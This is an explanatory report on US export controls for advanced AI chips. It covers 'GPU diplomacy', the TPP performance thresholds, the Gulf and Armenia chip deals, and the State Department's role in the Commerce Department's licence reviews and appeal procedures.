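# GPU diplomacy: how the United States trades access to advanced AI chips, and what the State Department does

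## AI chips and the US power to control their export

GPU diplomacy means using government permission to buy advanced AI chips to obtain commitments from a foreign government. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip. The United States can bargain this way because American companies design most of the world's best AI chips and US law lets the government decide which foreign buyers may have them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the export licences. The State Department advises Commerce on licence applications and negotiates with foreign governments. The White House can lead on policy itself or overrule both departments.

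That last power is not just a formality. In November 2026 BIS released a major rule on chips under its own name, yet the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release that went with it, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for artificial intelligence.)

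### The chips and who makes them

Engineers first built GPUs to draw computer graphics, which requires doing the same simple calculation for many points on a screen at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that this parallel design also suits AI better than an ordinary central processor does, because the core of AI computation is multiplying matrices and vectors, which are grids and lists of numbers. Since 2017 Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, has also put special circuits for matrix arithmetic into its data-centre GPUs. The first version could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, in one tick of the chip's clock.

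An advanced AI chip is a processor used to train or run large AI models and powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Most are GPUs, but Google's tensor processing units and other purpose-built AI processors also count if they are fast enough.

One such chip is of little use for building a leading model. Training means passing enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusting its internal numbers each time, and the work grows with the size of the model, the volume of data and the number of passes. Sastry, Heim and colleagues write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training and running AI at large scale often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre. The chips have to be close together because they constantly exchange partial results, and distance slows the exchange. Chips are getting faster, but demand for computing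 is growing more quickly, so developers have to make up much of the difference by buying more chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months, while they find that the speed of Nvidia's best chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a standard format for AI, has doubled only every 1.43 years (about 17 months).

Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is easier for a government to control than data or algorithms, which are information that anyone can copy. Chips are physical objects, so suppliers can withhold them and officials can count them, as Sastry and colleagues point out, and a big cluster uses enough electricity to be noticeable. They also note that some specialised systems perform impressively on far less compute. Controlling chips therefore gives a government more control over large general-purpose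 models than over AI as a whole.

The US hold on chip exports also depends on there being few sellers. Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes its recent GPUs on production lines tailored to them. TSMC relies on lithography machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Each step takes years of accumulated skill and very large investments, so newcomers are rare. Nvidia is further protected by its software, because it has spent many years building code libraries that AI developers now use routinely. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's lead in performance, but not by enough to shift the market much. A larger shift would hardly matter to Washington, because all three companies are American.

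American control over AI chip exports would matter less if a foreign company made comparable chips. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes the problem of "foreign availability": if a buyer can get a comparable product elsewhere, an export control fails and American firms lose the sale. Since 1969 Congress has told the government to take this into account. Foreign availability also weakens the US in bargaining, because buyers will offer little for permission to buy something they can easily get elsewhere. The better the Ascend AI chips made by China's Huawei can substitute for American ones, the less an American licence is worth.

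### The law

The United States controls AI chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the President broad authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. Earlier export control laws repeatedly expired. According to the Congressional Research Service, presidents used emergency powers to keep controls in force for most of the period from 1994 to 2018. The 2018 act has no expiry date. The State Department runs a separate licensing system for weapons, but its list does not include AI chips.

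BIS carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which include the Commerce Control List. The list gives each type of controlled item a classification number. The two most important here are 3A090, which covers the chips, and 4A090, which covers computers that contain them, so a seller cannot avoid the rules by shipping the chips inside a server. Each entry also gives a reason for control, and the main one for 3A090 is "regional stability". The United States draws its "national security" controls from a list it shares with other countries, but regional stability is a foreign policy ground on which it acts alone. It can therefore tighten or relax the chip rules for a given country without asking its allies.

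Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. The US can still control their export through the foreign direct product rule, which extends its jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out a product test and a destination test for AI chips. A foreign-made chip meets the product test if it falls under an entry such as 3A090 and is either the direct product of listed US technology or software, or made in a factory where a major component, such as an essential machine, is the product of such technology. It meets the destination test if the seller knows that it is going to any destination worldwide. Very few advanced AI chips fall outside the rule, because advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools or software.

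BIS enforces rules of this kind against foreign companies. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS fined the German manufacturer Bosch about $36 million in June 2026 under an older foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had made sensors and car software in plants that relied on equipment derived from US technology, and the goods went to Huawei without a US licence.

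US export regulations cover AI chips worldwide, but they require a licence only for certain destinations, buyers and uses. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide jurisdiction but removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, an unenforced January 2025 scheme for sorting all countries into tiers. Washington can therefore add a country to the licensing list without first having to extend its jurisdiction to chips made in Taiwan.

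### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, the regulations use a number called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each step as two operations.

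One example is the Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022 and became the standard chip for training large models. The version for large servers performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, at about 1,979 trillion operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 is also roughly 15,800. TPP includes the bit length because otherwise a chip would seem twice as powerful when doing less precise arithmetic. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts. Speeds quoted in brochures sometimes assume that many of the numbers are zero and that the chip can skip them, but the official measure excludes this shortcut.

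A data-centre chip falls under the stricter part of entry 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. One with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls there if its performance density, which is its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, so it is covered. Without this second test, a buyer could assemble many smaller, equally efficient chips instead. A lower band of 3A090 covers somewhat weaker processors. Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres are exempt from the entry if their TPP is below 4,800.

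TPP can also be added up across chips. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, so officials can set a limit for a whole shipment or data centre in the same unit.

### Licences, exceptions and review policies

An export licence is case-by-case permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer abroad. The regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile require applicants for chip licences to submit a purchase order and the chips' total processing performance (TPP), and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity on the order. A buyer who wants more chips the next year therefore needs another decision from Washington, which can help the United States hold that buyer's government to its promises.

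A licence exception lets qualifying exports go ahead without an individual licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) covered small quantities, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year for each recipient.

When an exporter needs a licence, its chances depend heavily on the review policy officials apply. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its merits. In January, BIS published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that moved exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to a limit on memory speed and a list of conditions. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies seldom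 apply when they expect a refusal.

Changes of this sort can matter as much as years of engineering. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times and calculate that recent policy changes could shrink it to 3.54 times, a reduction by a factor of about 6.7. At the pace they measure for 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's best chips take nearly four years to improve by that factor.

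A licence cannot guarantee where the chips end up. Diversion is the passing of controlled chips to a buyer or place the licence does not allow, for instance when a trading company in a third country orders servers and secretly sends them on to China. Remote access lets a customer in one country rent chips in another and use them over a network without possessing them. For a long time the rules dealt mainly with the movement of hardware and left much remote access unrestricted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, now restricts it when the customer is a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo and the amount of compute is large.

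### From China to the rest of the world

The first controls specifically on AI chips, which BIS brought into force in stages between 7 and 21 October 2022, were aimed at China. KPMG (2022) listed military decision-making, weapons design and surveillance among the uses that concerned the government. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers that stayed just within the limits, and China might also have obtained the full-strength versions through other countries. A year later BIS addressed both problems. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the technical thresholds in 3A090 and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries that the regulations already grouped together over security, missile technology or arms embargoes, with exceptions for some close partners. The countries covered included Saudi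 Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Armenia. Few people in Washington saw these states as adversaries in the way they saw China, and some were rich, friendly and eager to build data centres. Refusing them outright would have been hard to justify, but they now needed the US government's approval to buy the best chips in quantity, and it could ask for something in return.

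## What "GPU diplomacy" means

GPU diplomacy begins when the US government asks for something in return for access to advanced AI chips. Officials, executives and analysts have several names for this, and they also use some of them for quite different activities.

### The names in use

"Chip diplomacy" is the most common term. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American negotiators had promised Armenia better access to Nvidia chips to help secure a preliminary peace agreement with Azerbaijan. The newspaper presented the offer as a striking example of what the US administration calls "chip diplomacy", according to the Armenian news agency Armenpress (*Pashinyan has clear public mandate to establish peace with Azerbaijan*). Nvidia executive Rev Lebaredian told the Journal that "for this administration, chip diplomacy is front and center" (Ostiller, 2026, *US Promised Armenia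 Nvidia Chips as Part of Azerbaijan Peace Deal*).

In an earlier use, "chip diplomacy" referred to partnerships between governments over semiconductor supply chains. Hess and Kleinhans (2023), in *Chip Diplomacy*, examined more than 150 government documents on these partnerships, in which governments discussed shortages, research and moving production out of China. The United States and the European Union entered them largely because they depended on Asian factories and chemicals, so Washington was often the side in need. As late as June 2026, Aleksanian (2026) wrote in *In a world where war can disrupt the flow of compute* that talk of chip diplomacy still centred on flashpoints such as Taiwan. Writers also apply the label to company heads. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) calls Jensen Huang, who resigned as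 Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, the world's finest "chip diplomat", because he courted Washington, Taipei and Beijing at once to keep his sales to China.

"Compute diplomacy" is less ambiguous. Mohammed Soliman used it in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, to describe the second Trump administration's approach to the Gulf. The administration had just let one Saudi and one Emirati company buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. "AI diplomacy" is broader and can refer to either side's policy. Leber (2025), in *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed, or is it doomed to fail?*, uses it for the American side, while DGA Group, a consultancy, had used it in *AI Diplomacy Emerges as a Key Factor in Gulf Foreign Policy* (2024) for the way AI ambitions were changing Saudi and Emirati foreign policy.

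"GPU diplomacy" is not an established term, and its origin is unknown. The nearest wording comes from Bank of America analysts, who described the role of AI chips in trade negotiations as "GPU as the new 'coin of the realm'" in a May 2025 note quoted by Fortune (2025). The term is useful because it specifies the kind of chip being traded. Most semiconductors, such as those in cars and washing machines, play no part in these deals. But it is slightly too narrow, since export controls also cover AI chips that are not GPUs.

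### Three conditions

A case counts as GPU diplomacy if one government can withhold advanced AI chips that another wants, and makes permission to buy them depend on something the other government does.

GPU diplomacy depends first on the power to withhold chips, because permission is worth nothing to a buyer who does not need it. The Next Web's *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips* points out that officials can grant, refuse, expand or delay an export licence without passing a law or spending money. This power weakens as buyers become able to get advanced chips from other countries. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, thinks the Gulf states could still pursue their AI plans without Washington by a longer and more complicated route through Beijing, so an American refusal would delay the plans and make them more expensive but would not end them. *A Framework for the Private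 Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that control over compute will inevitably stop working as a foreign policy tool once a rival chip ecosystem is in place.

GPU diplomacy depends on a government wanting the chips, even though the buyer is usually a company, because only a government can make peace, change its laws or keep Chinese equipment out of its networks. If a data-centre firm wants chips and its government is indifferent, Washington can get concessions from the firm but little from the state. Even neighbouring governments differ in how much they want chips. Soliman writes that the United Arab Emirates hopes to export computing capacity to other continents, while Oman has avoided betting on giant data centres and is investing in chip design, testing and silicon production. An offer of 100,000 GPUs would presumably win fewer concessions from Oman than from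 the Emirates.

The last condition, that permission depends on the other government's conduct, makes the practice diplomacy. It is also the hardest to establish, because outsiders seldom have the documents to show whether Washington would have decided differently had the other government acted differently. The Next Web notes that in the Armenian case nobody has published the licence terms, and the Commerce Department has not said publicly whether it can make a licence conditional on a diplomatic outcome. Observers have to rely on timing, leaks and what the participants choose to tell reporters.

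Soliman objects to describing the Gulf deals in this way. He argues that they are moving beyond a "narrow quid-pro-quo" towards shared technical standards, joint safeguards and jointly built infrastructure, which he calls "compute-for-alignment". He may be right about the character of the relationship, but if Washington would refuse the chips to a government that chose Chinese systems over American ones, the deal is still an exchange, though the buyer's obligations are vague and last for years. In 2024, DGA Group described the Emirati position as a significant but precarious turn away from China "in exchange for" American technology. Some of the alignment probably does follow simply from using American hardware and software, without Washington requiring it, and if all of it did, Soliman's objection would succeed.

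The condition does not require the other government to be friendly. In 2025 the United States agreed to license some Nvidia and AMD chips in return for China loosening its controls on rare-earth magnets, according to Fortune (2025), and that exchange meets all three conditions. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) discusses a second arrangement from that year, in which the administration allowed chip exports to China for a 15 per cent share of the revenue. That arrangement does not meet all three conditions, because American companies were to pay the US government and China had to do nothing in return.

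### Differences from similar practices

Plain export control aims to keep chips away from a buyer, while GPU diplomacy lets the buyer's government gain access by meeting conditions. The same licensing law could serve either purpose. The controls of October 2022 gave China no list of steps that would restore its access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) shows how such steps could be added. It proposes an international regime in which states keep their access to the best chips by regulating advanced AI. A "Secure Chips Agreement" could loosen the restrictions even on China if inspectors could verify China's assurances.

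Under export promotion, the sale itself is the goal, so the government helps its companies sell and has no reason to hold a shipment back. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the United States should move from mainly protecting its technology to promoting it abroad, partly to crowd out Chinese suppliers. The current administration wants both the sales and concessions in return, and these aims conflict. If foreign officials believe that Washington wants the sale for its own sake, they have less reason to offer anything for it.

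GPU diplomacy most closely resembles arms sales. Weapons exports also need government permission, and buyers depend on the seller for spare parts, much as data-centre operators need each new generation of chips to stay competitive. But most weapons go to armed forces, while most AI chips go to companies that use them for many customers. Soliman sees another difference in the commitments that follow. The United States long defended Gulf oil infrastructure as part of an oil-for-security relationship. He argues that data centres create "shared interests, not binding security liabilities", because operators can move computing work elsewhere if someone attacks a site. This seems optimistic, because the government of a country that has put tens of billions of dollars into a few campuses may well expect American protection, even if Washington doesn't think it has promised any.

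The US government pays for foreign aid with money that Congress has to appropriate, while foreign buyers pay the full commercial price for chips. Leber reports that the Saudi crown prince spoke in November 2025 of a possible $50 billion in purchases. The Next Web compares the licence to a visa, which costs the issuing state very little but can matter enormously to the applicant. The comparison holds for the US budget, but licensing also carries the risk that chips end up in the wrong hands.

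GPU diplomacy is a kind of technology diplomacy, which The Strategist's *Tech diplomacy* (2024) defines as technological collaboration across sectors and between countries. The article's main example is the campaign against Huawei's 5G telephone networks, in which the State Department's Clean Network brought together 60 countries and 200 telecommunications companies. Like GPU diplomacy, that campaign asked governments to do something, but the rival suppliers the article mentions, Nokia and Ericsson, are Finnish and Swedish. The United States was therefore persuading governments to buy from others and had no comparable product of its own to withhold.

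### Some hypothetical cases

If a firm orders 20,000 GPUs for a country where US rules require no licence, the sale is ordinary trade, however grateful the country's government may be, because it does not need Washington's approval. It would become GPU diplomacy if American officials then threatened to require a licence unless the country changed its policy towards China, even if they never carried out the threat.

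Suppose a hospital group in a country where a licence is required applies for 3,000 chips. Officials find nothing wrong, and BIS approves the sale without asking the hospital's government for anything. This is routine licensing, even if BIS requires the hospital to guard the building and report on who uses the chips, because those duties fall on the buyer and protect the chips themselves. The Gulf approvals of November 2025 carried "rigorous security and reporting requirements" of this kind for the two companies. It would no longer be routine licensing if BIS withheld the licence until the country's government passed its own export control law or began inspecting cargo at its ports. The purpose would still be security, but a state would be changing its conduct to get chips.

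A chip company that lobbies Washington for a foreign customer is not practising GPU diplomacy, because it cannot authorise the sale, though it can help make a deal possible. Ostiller reports that Nvidia built ties with Armenia independently of the US government, and that the American ambassador there personally asked Commerce officials whether they could authorise the sale. Her request was also only advocacy, even though she was a public official. The negotiators made the bargain by linking the licences to the peace talks.

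Cloud access is harder to classify. If the United States offered a country the use of 10,000 GPUs in a Virginia data centre in return for support in a dispute over technical standards, the offer would strictly fall outside the definition, because nobody in that country would be buying a chip. The United States might also have no power to refuse access, since the November 2026 limits on remote access leave customers from most countries free to rent computing power from an American provider. If the US government paid for the computing power, the offer would be a form of aid. If the customer did need permission, the exchange would work like GPU diplomacy, and US leverage would last longer than with a chip sale, because a provider can switch off an account far more easily than anyone can retrieve a server.

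Last, imagine that Washington has promised a country 100,000 chips, 20,000 have arrived, and American officials threaten to stop the rest unless its government ends a military agreement with China. This meets all three conditions, since diplomacy includes threats as well as offers. The threat concerns only the 80,000 chips still to come. According to an analysis from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, the Gulf chip deals are almost impossible to reverse once the hardware is in a foreign data centre. Washington still controls later deliveries and later generations of chips. That control can give it a great deal of bargaining power, which it gives up slowly if it approves exports in small portions. According to Soliman's memo, a one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 500,000 chips, so an approval for 35,000 covers about 7 per cent of them.

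### What "allocating chips" can mean

News reports often say that the United States has "allocated" or "given" a country a certain number of chips. These words can mean four different things, and the U.S. government controls only some of them.

The first possible meaning is legal permission, in the form of an export licence. When BIS grants a licence, no chips are shipped or reserved, and the buyer still has to find money, electricity and a seller. Soliman complains in his memo that the time between approval and delivery is undefined, which matters because a chip's advantage is short-lived and a late delivery can spoil the return on the investment.

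A national quota limits a whole country's access to advanced AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed such limits on most of the world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* likens the rule's three tiers to first class, coach and no ticket. Quotas can also be negotiated. CNAS describes a 2025 deal for the United States to enable the Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Washington can set a quota, but it cannot make anyone fill it. CSIS points out that cloud companies choose their sites for cheap power, easy construction and financial incentives. A country with a generous quota but a weak electricity grid may therefore receive very few chips.

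When demand exceeds what TSMC can make, Nvidia has to decide which customers to supply first, and an export licence does not move a buyer up the queue. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with about 260,000 GPUs. The Standard's *Nvidia partners with South Korean government companies to boost AI development* reports that about 50,000 were for a government cloud project, with the same number each for Samsung, SK and Hyundai. The deal came from talks between Nvidia, the three companies and Korea's science ministry, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Forges AI Deals With South Korea's Biggest Companies* (2025). The GPUs were to be supplied over several years, and Nvidia said that deployment would start with 13,000 at Korean cloud providers, or 5 per cent of the total. The US government can affect the queue only indirectly, since each licence it refuses leaves more chips for other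 customers.

Finally, a government can buy chips or hand them out itself. South Korea announced plans in February 2025 to acquire GPUs for a national computing centre through a public-private partnership, Fortune (2025) reported. As a customer, the Korean state can decide which of its universities and companies use them. In GPU diplomacy, the United States permits purchases but does not buy chips from Nvidia and ship them to Abu Dhabi or Yerevan, as it might send grain or vaccines. When American negotiators offer a government 50,000 chips, they are offering permission for someone to buy up to 50,000 at full price, whenever Nvidia can deliver.

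## The State Department's vote on export licences

When American negotiators offer a government permission to buy chips, a company must still apply for an export licence. The State Department can recommend approval or refusal and appeal a decision it disagrees with, but other officials can overrule it at every stage up to the President.

### From application to decision

Suppose an American server maker wants to sell 10,000 AI chips to a data-centre company in a country for which the chips need an export licence. The seller files an application electronically with BIS. *Part 750*, which sets out the procedure in the export regulations, gives BIS nine days from registering the application to check that the seller has classified the chips correctly, ask for any missing documents and, unless it can decide alone, refer the application to the State, Defense and Energy departments. BIS also considers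 the intended use, the reliability of each company involved and any available intelligence.

The three departments can review any application, though they may tell BIS that they do not want to see certain types. Part 750 lists each department's main concerns. Energy's main concern is nuclear proliferation. State's list is the longest. It runs from national security and missile technology to crime control and sanctions, and it includes regional stability, the main ground for controlling AI chips. Defense's list also includes regional stability, so State and Defense have the most obvious interest in the server maker's application.

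Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. *Export Controls*, a June 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes these recommendations as independent, so State can oppose a sale that Defense supports. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation behind them. If it doesn't do so in time, the rules treat it as having no objection, so State can't stop a sale by ignoring the application.

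If the departments disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees. President Clinton's Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), set out this appeals procedure, and BIS still uses it. The procedure's time limits are all in calendar days.

| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | State, Defense and Energy, separately | 30 | 39 |
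| Operating Committee | The chair alone | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal | Any dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Appeal | Any dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | Any dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The chair of the Operating Committee, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, makes the decision without a vote. The chair considers the recommendations first and can hear the applicant in person. The chair can approve a sale even if State, Defense and Energy all oppose it, though any of them can then appeal. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must make the appeal in writing, so a department needs the support of its political leaders to appeal.

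The voting members of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy are assistant secretaries from the four departments, and those of the Export Administration Review Board are the four cabinet secretaries. Commerce chairs both bodies. (The 1995 order also gave a vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which State absorbed in 1999.) The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA take part in both without a vote. State therefore has one vote in four and needs two other departments to form a majority. Part 750 contains no rule for a two-to-two tie.

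State cannot veto a licence in these committees, but it can delay one. If it objects at every level, a licence that might have come on day 39 waits until day 90, and then for a decision by the President, who has no deadline. State can also appeal against a refusal, which matters if its diplomats have promised chips to a government and Defense wants to block the export.

An amendment to the defence bill for fiscal year 2022 would have changed this balance, but it got no further than the House of Representatives. It would have let any one agency's view dominate decisions about national security and foreign policy, according to *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The firm warned that this could politicise a committee able to "make or break" transactions worth billions of dollars.

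### Assurances from the other government

An application can take much longer than 90 days because several kinds of delay do not count towards the limit. The most important for diplomacy is the wait for a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods, when BIS would have to reject the sale without one. BIS has five days to send the request for an assurance to the Secretary of State, who has ten days to raise it with the foreign government. The foreign government has no deadline to respond, but once the assurance arrives, BIS has five days to issue the licence.

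At this point State does more than give an opinion, because its diplomats obtain the promise that the licence depends on. But that promise is about proper use of the chips, for instance that they will stay in the named data centre and out of military hands. The list of permitted delays does not include waiting for a government to consider a peace treaty. Officials who want that kind of concession have to negotiate it outside the licensing process and then use the licence to carry out the deal.

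A foreign government can also affect the result by preventing the check that BIS sometimes makes on a buyer before deciding on a licence, because BIS takes the obstruction into account. If a bilateral arrangement requires consultation with the other government, the time this takes does not count towards the time limit either. An agreement with a chip buyer's government could therefore add further talks to the licensing process.

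### Who reviews the applications at State

For years the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN) coordinated State's position on these licences. An archived State Department page from 2009 describes an ISN office that reviewed exports of high-performance computers and represented the department on the Operating Committee.

In July 2025 State merged ISN with its arms control bureau to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno (2026) credits the new bureau with protecting national security and American industry through "robust export controls". The bureau has almost certainly inherited ISN's licence reviews. DiNanno also describes a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which leads State's work on AI-related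 threats to national security and would be an obvious office to consult about a large chip sale.

Another of GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports, a February 2025 study of firearms exports, gives the most detailed public account of how State forms its position. A shared computer platform sent ISN applications for items controlled for national security or regional stability, which would include most chip cases. ISN then asked the relevant regional and specialist bureaus for their views. An application that raised a human rights concern in Latin America, for example, might go to the human rights and Western Hemisphere bureaus. ISN weighed their answers and sent Commerce one position for the whole department. For a chip sale, the regional bureau could assess the foreign government's ties with China, and human rights officials could ask whether police would use the data centre for surveillance.

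GAO found that this consultation often worked badly. State had no department-wide guidance, and officials in one bureau did not know that applications had a deadline. Another bureau would have recommended denial in a couple of cases but answered too late, and Commerce approved the licences. In 2020 ISN had also told Commerce, in "do-not-staff" memos, not to send State certain types of firearms application for 47 countries. Seven of those countries were on the human rights bureau's 2023 list of places needing extra scrutiny. Officials in every reviewing bureau that GAO interviewed were unaware of the memos.

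These findings may not all apply to chips. Much of the duplication GAO criticised arose because State's economic bureau also coordinated some firearms reviews, a role it would not have had in an application controlled only for regional stability. Missed deadlines are a risk for all goods, because a late answer counts as consent.

### Where State does issue the licence

State has far more power over weapons than over chips. Its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, part of the Bureau of Political-Military Affairs (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022), administers the arms export rules and decides applications for items on the US Munitions List. It may ask the Defense Department for advice, and Commerce does not chair the process. According to a US submission to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the government must report some arms exports to Congress before approving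 them, depending on their value, type and destination. Part 750 requires advance notice to Congress only in special cases, such as sensitive exports to the military or police of Iran, North Korea or Syria.

According to GAO, State limits an arms licence to one end user, while Commerce may allow several. Arms exporters must register with State and pay fees, but Commerce requires neither. State relies mainly on embassy staff to check what buyers do with the goods, while Commerce relies mainly on its own export control officers abroad.

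State can lose control of goods if the government moves them from one list to the other. In March 2020 most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms passed to Commerce, and State could then only make recommendations about those exports, not decide on them. But it kept some influence. After criminals had obtained some legally exported guns, including one used in a political assassination, Commerce asked State to identify the destinations where this was most likely to happen. State listed 36 countries. In 2024 Commerce adopted the list, set a presumption of denial for sales to non-government buyers there, and revoked existing licences. State could not easily have achieved this by voting on single applications. If it wants a lasting say over chips, helping to write the rules may matter more than voting on each sale.

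### State's seat on the End-User Review Committee

State also votes in the End-User Review Committee on which foreign companies should face extra restrictions or get easier access. Commerce chairs the committee, Defense and Energy also sit on it, and the Treasury joins for some decisions.

The committee is best known for deciding who is on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other parties that need special permission to receive US goods, usually because officials consider them a threat to American security or foreign policy. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry. It also chooses "validated end-users", trusted foreign buyers that can receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires unanimity to grant this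 status but only a majority to take it away, so here too it is harder to relax a restriction than to impose one.

At the first level, a single State vote can therefore keep a company on the Entity List or deny a buyer validated status, a power State lacks on ordinary licences. Any dissatisfied department can then take the matter to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where a majority is enough. If Commerce, Defense and Energy all want to remove a Chinese chip buyer from the list, State can delay them but they can outvote it at the committee. State would then have to appeal to the cabinet-level board and finally to the President. The Entity List rules do cover tied votes, sending a case up a level if a committee reaches no majority by its deadline. CustomsMobile still reproduced the same appeal rules in August 2026.

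### What GAO found

In its June 2025 report, GAO found that State, Defense and Energy often did not know what BIS knew about a buyer, although the written procedure is written as if they do. BIS worked on applications in an unclassified system, while the other departments received them in the Defense Department's classified system. BIS kept its reports on whether foreign buyers were genuine on a separate classified website, which few Defense and Energy staff could open. Energy officials said they did not always know that such a report existed.

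Some reviewers got round this by recommending denial to trigger the dispute procedure, in which all the departments receive more information. A vote against a licence is therefore not always an objection to the sale, so counting such votes would be a misleading way to measure how hawkish State or Defense was. The tactic also uses up time and staff on cases that a shared file might have settled.

GAO's other main finding concerns licence conditions, which let a department accept a sale while limiting its risks. For example, State might agree to a chip sale on condition that the data centre reports its customers. Officials from all three departments told GAO that BIS had removed conditions without consulting them. The Defense Department said BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed them. Defense officials found out only when they looked up old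 licences as precedents for new ones.

BIS disputed part of this. It said it had eventually imposed conditions on two of the seven licences. On the other five, it said, it had removed conditions that either repeated promises the exporter had made (three licences) or concerned goods or uses outside the transaction (two licences). It relied on a 2014 memo about standard conditions, but Defense said the memo gave BIS no right to act alone. BIS's explanation is plausible for these cases, and seven is a tiny number compared with the 37,943 applications it processed in 2023. But Defense came across the cases by chance, so GAO's report doesn't show how common the practice was. BIS told GAO that in 2023 it had agreed to send conditions that conflicted with the memo to the dispute procedure instead of removing them. GAO doubted that this would solve the problem, because in the seven cases BIS had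 acted after the dispute procedure was over.

Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, which included giving the other departments full information and consulting them before changing conditions. In December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further. GAO still considers the recommendations valid and lists all four as open.

### Fewer staff and longer waits

BIS was already short of people to handle licences. According to GAO, the number of applications BIS processed rose by 53 per cent between 2013 and 2023, while Export Administration, the unit that handles licensing and rule-writing, went from 217 funded positions in 2013 to 218 in 2024. That is about 174 applications per position, up from about 114, although many of the unit's employees do other work.

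TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation, reported that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licences. An office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff. Export Administration also had no permanent head. In May 2026 BIS listed Steven Haines as "performing the non-exclusive functions and duties" of the assistant secretary, who normally chairs the Advisory Committee on Export Policy.

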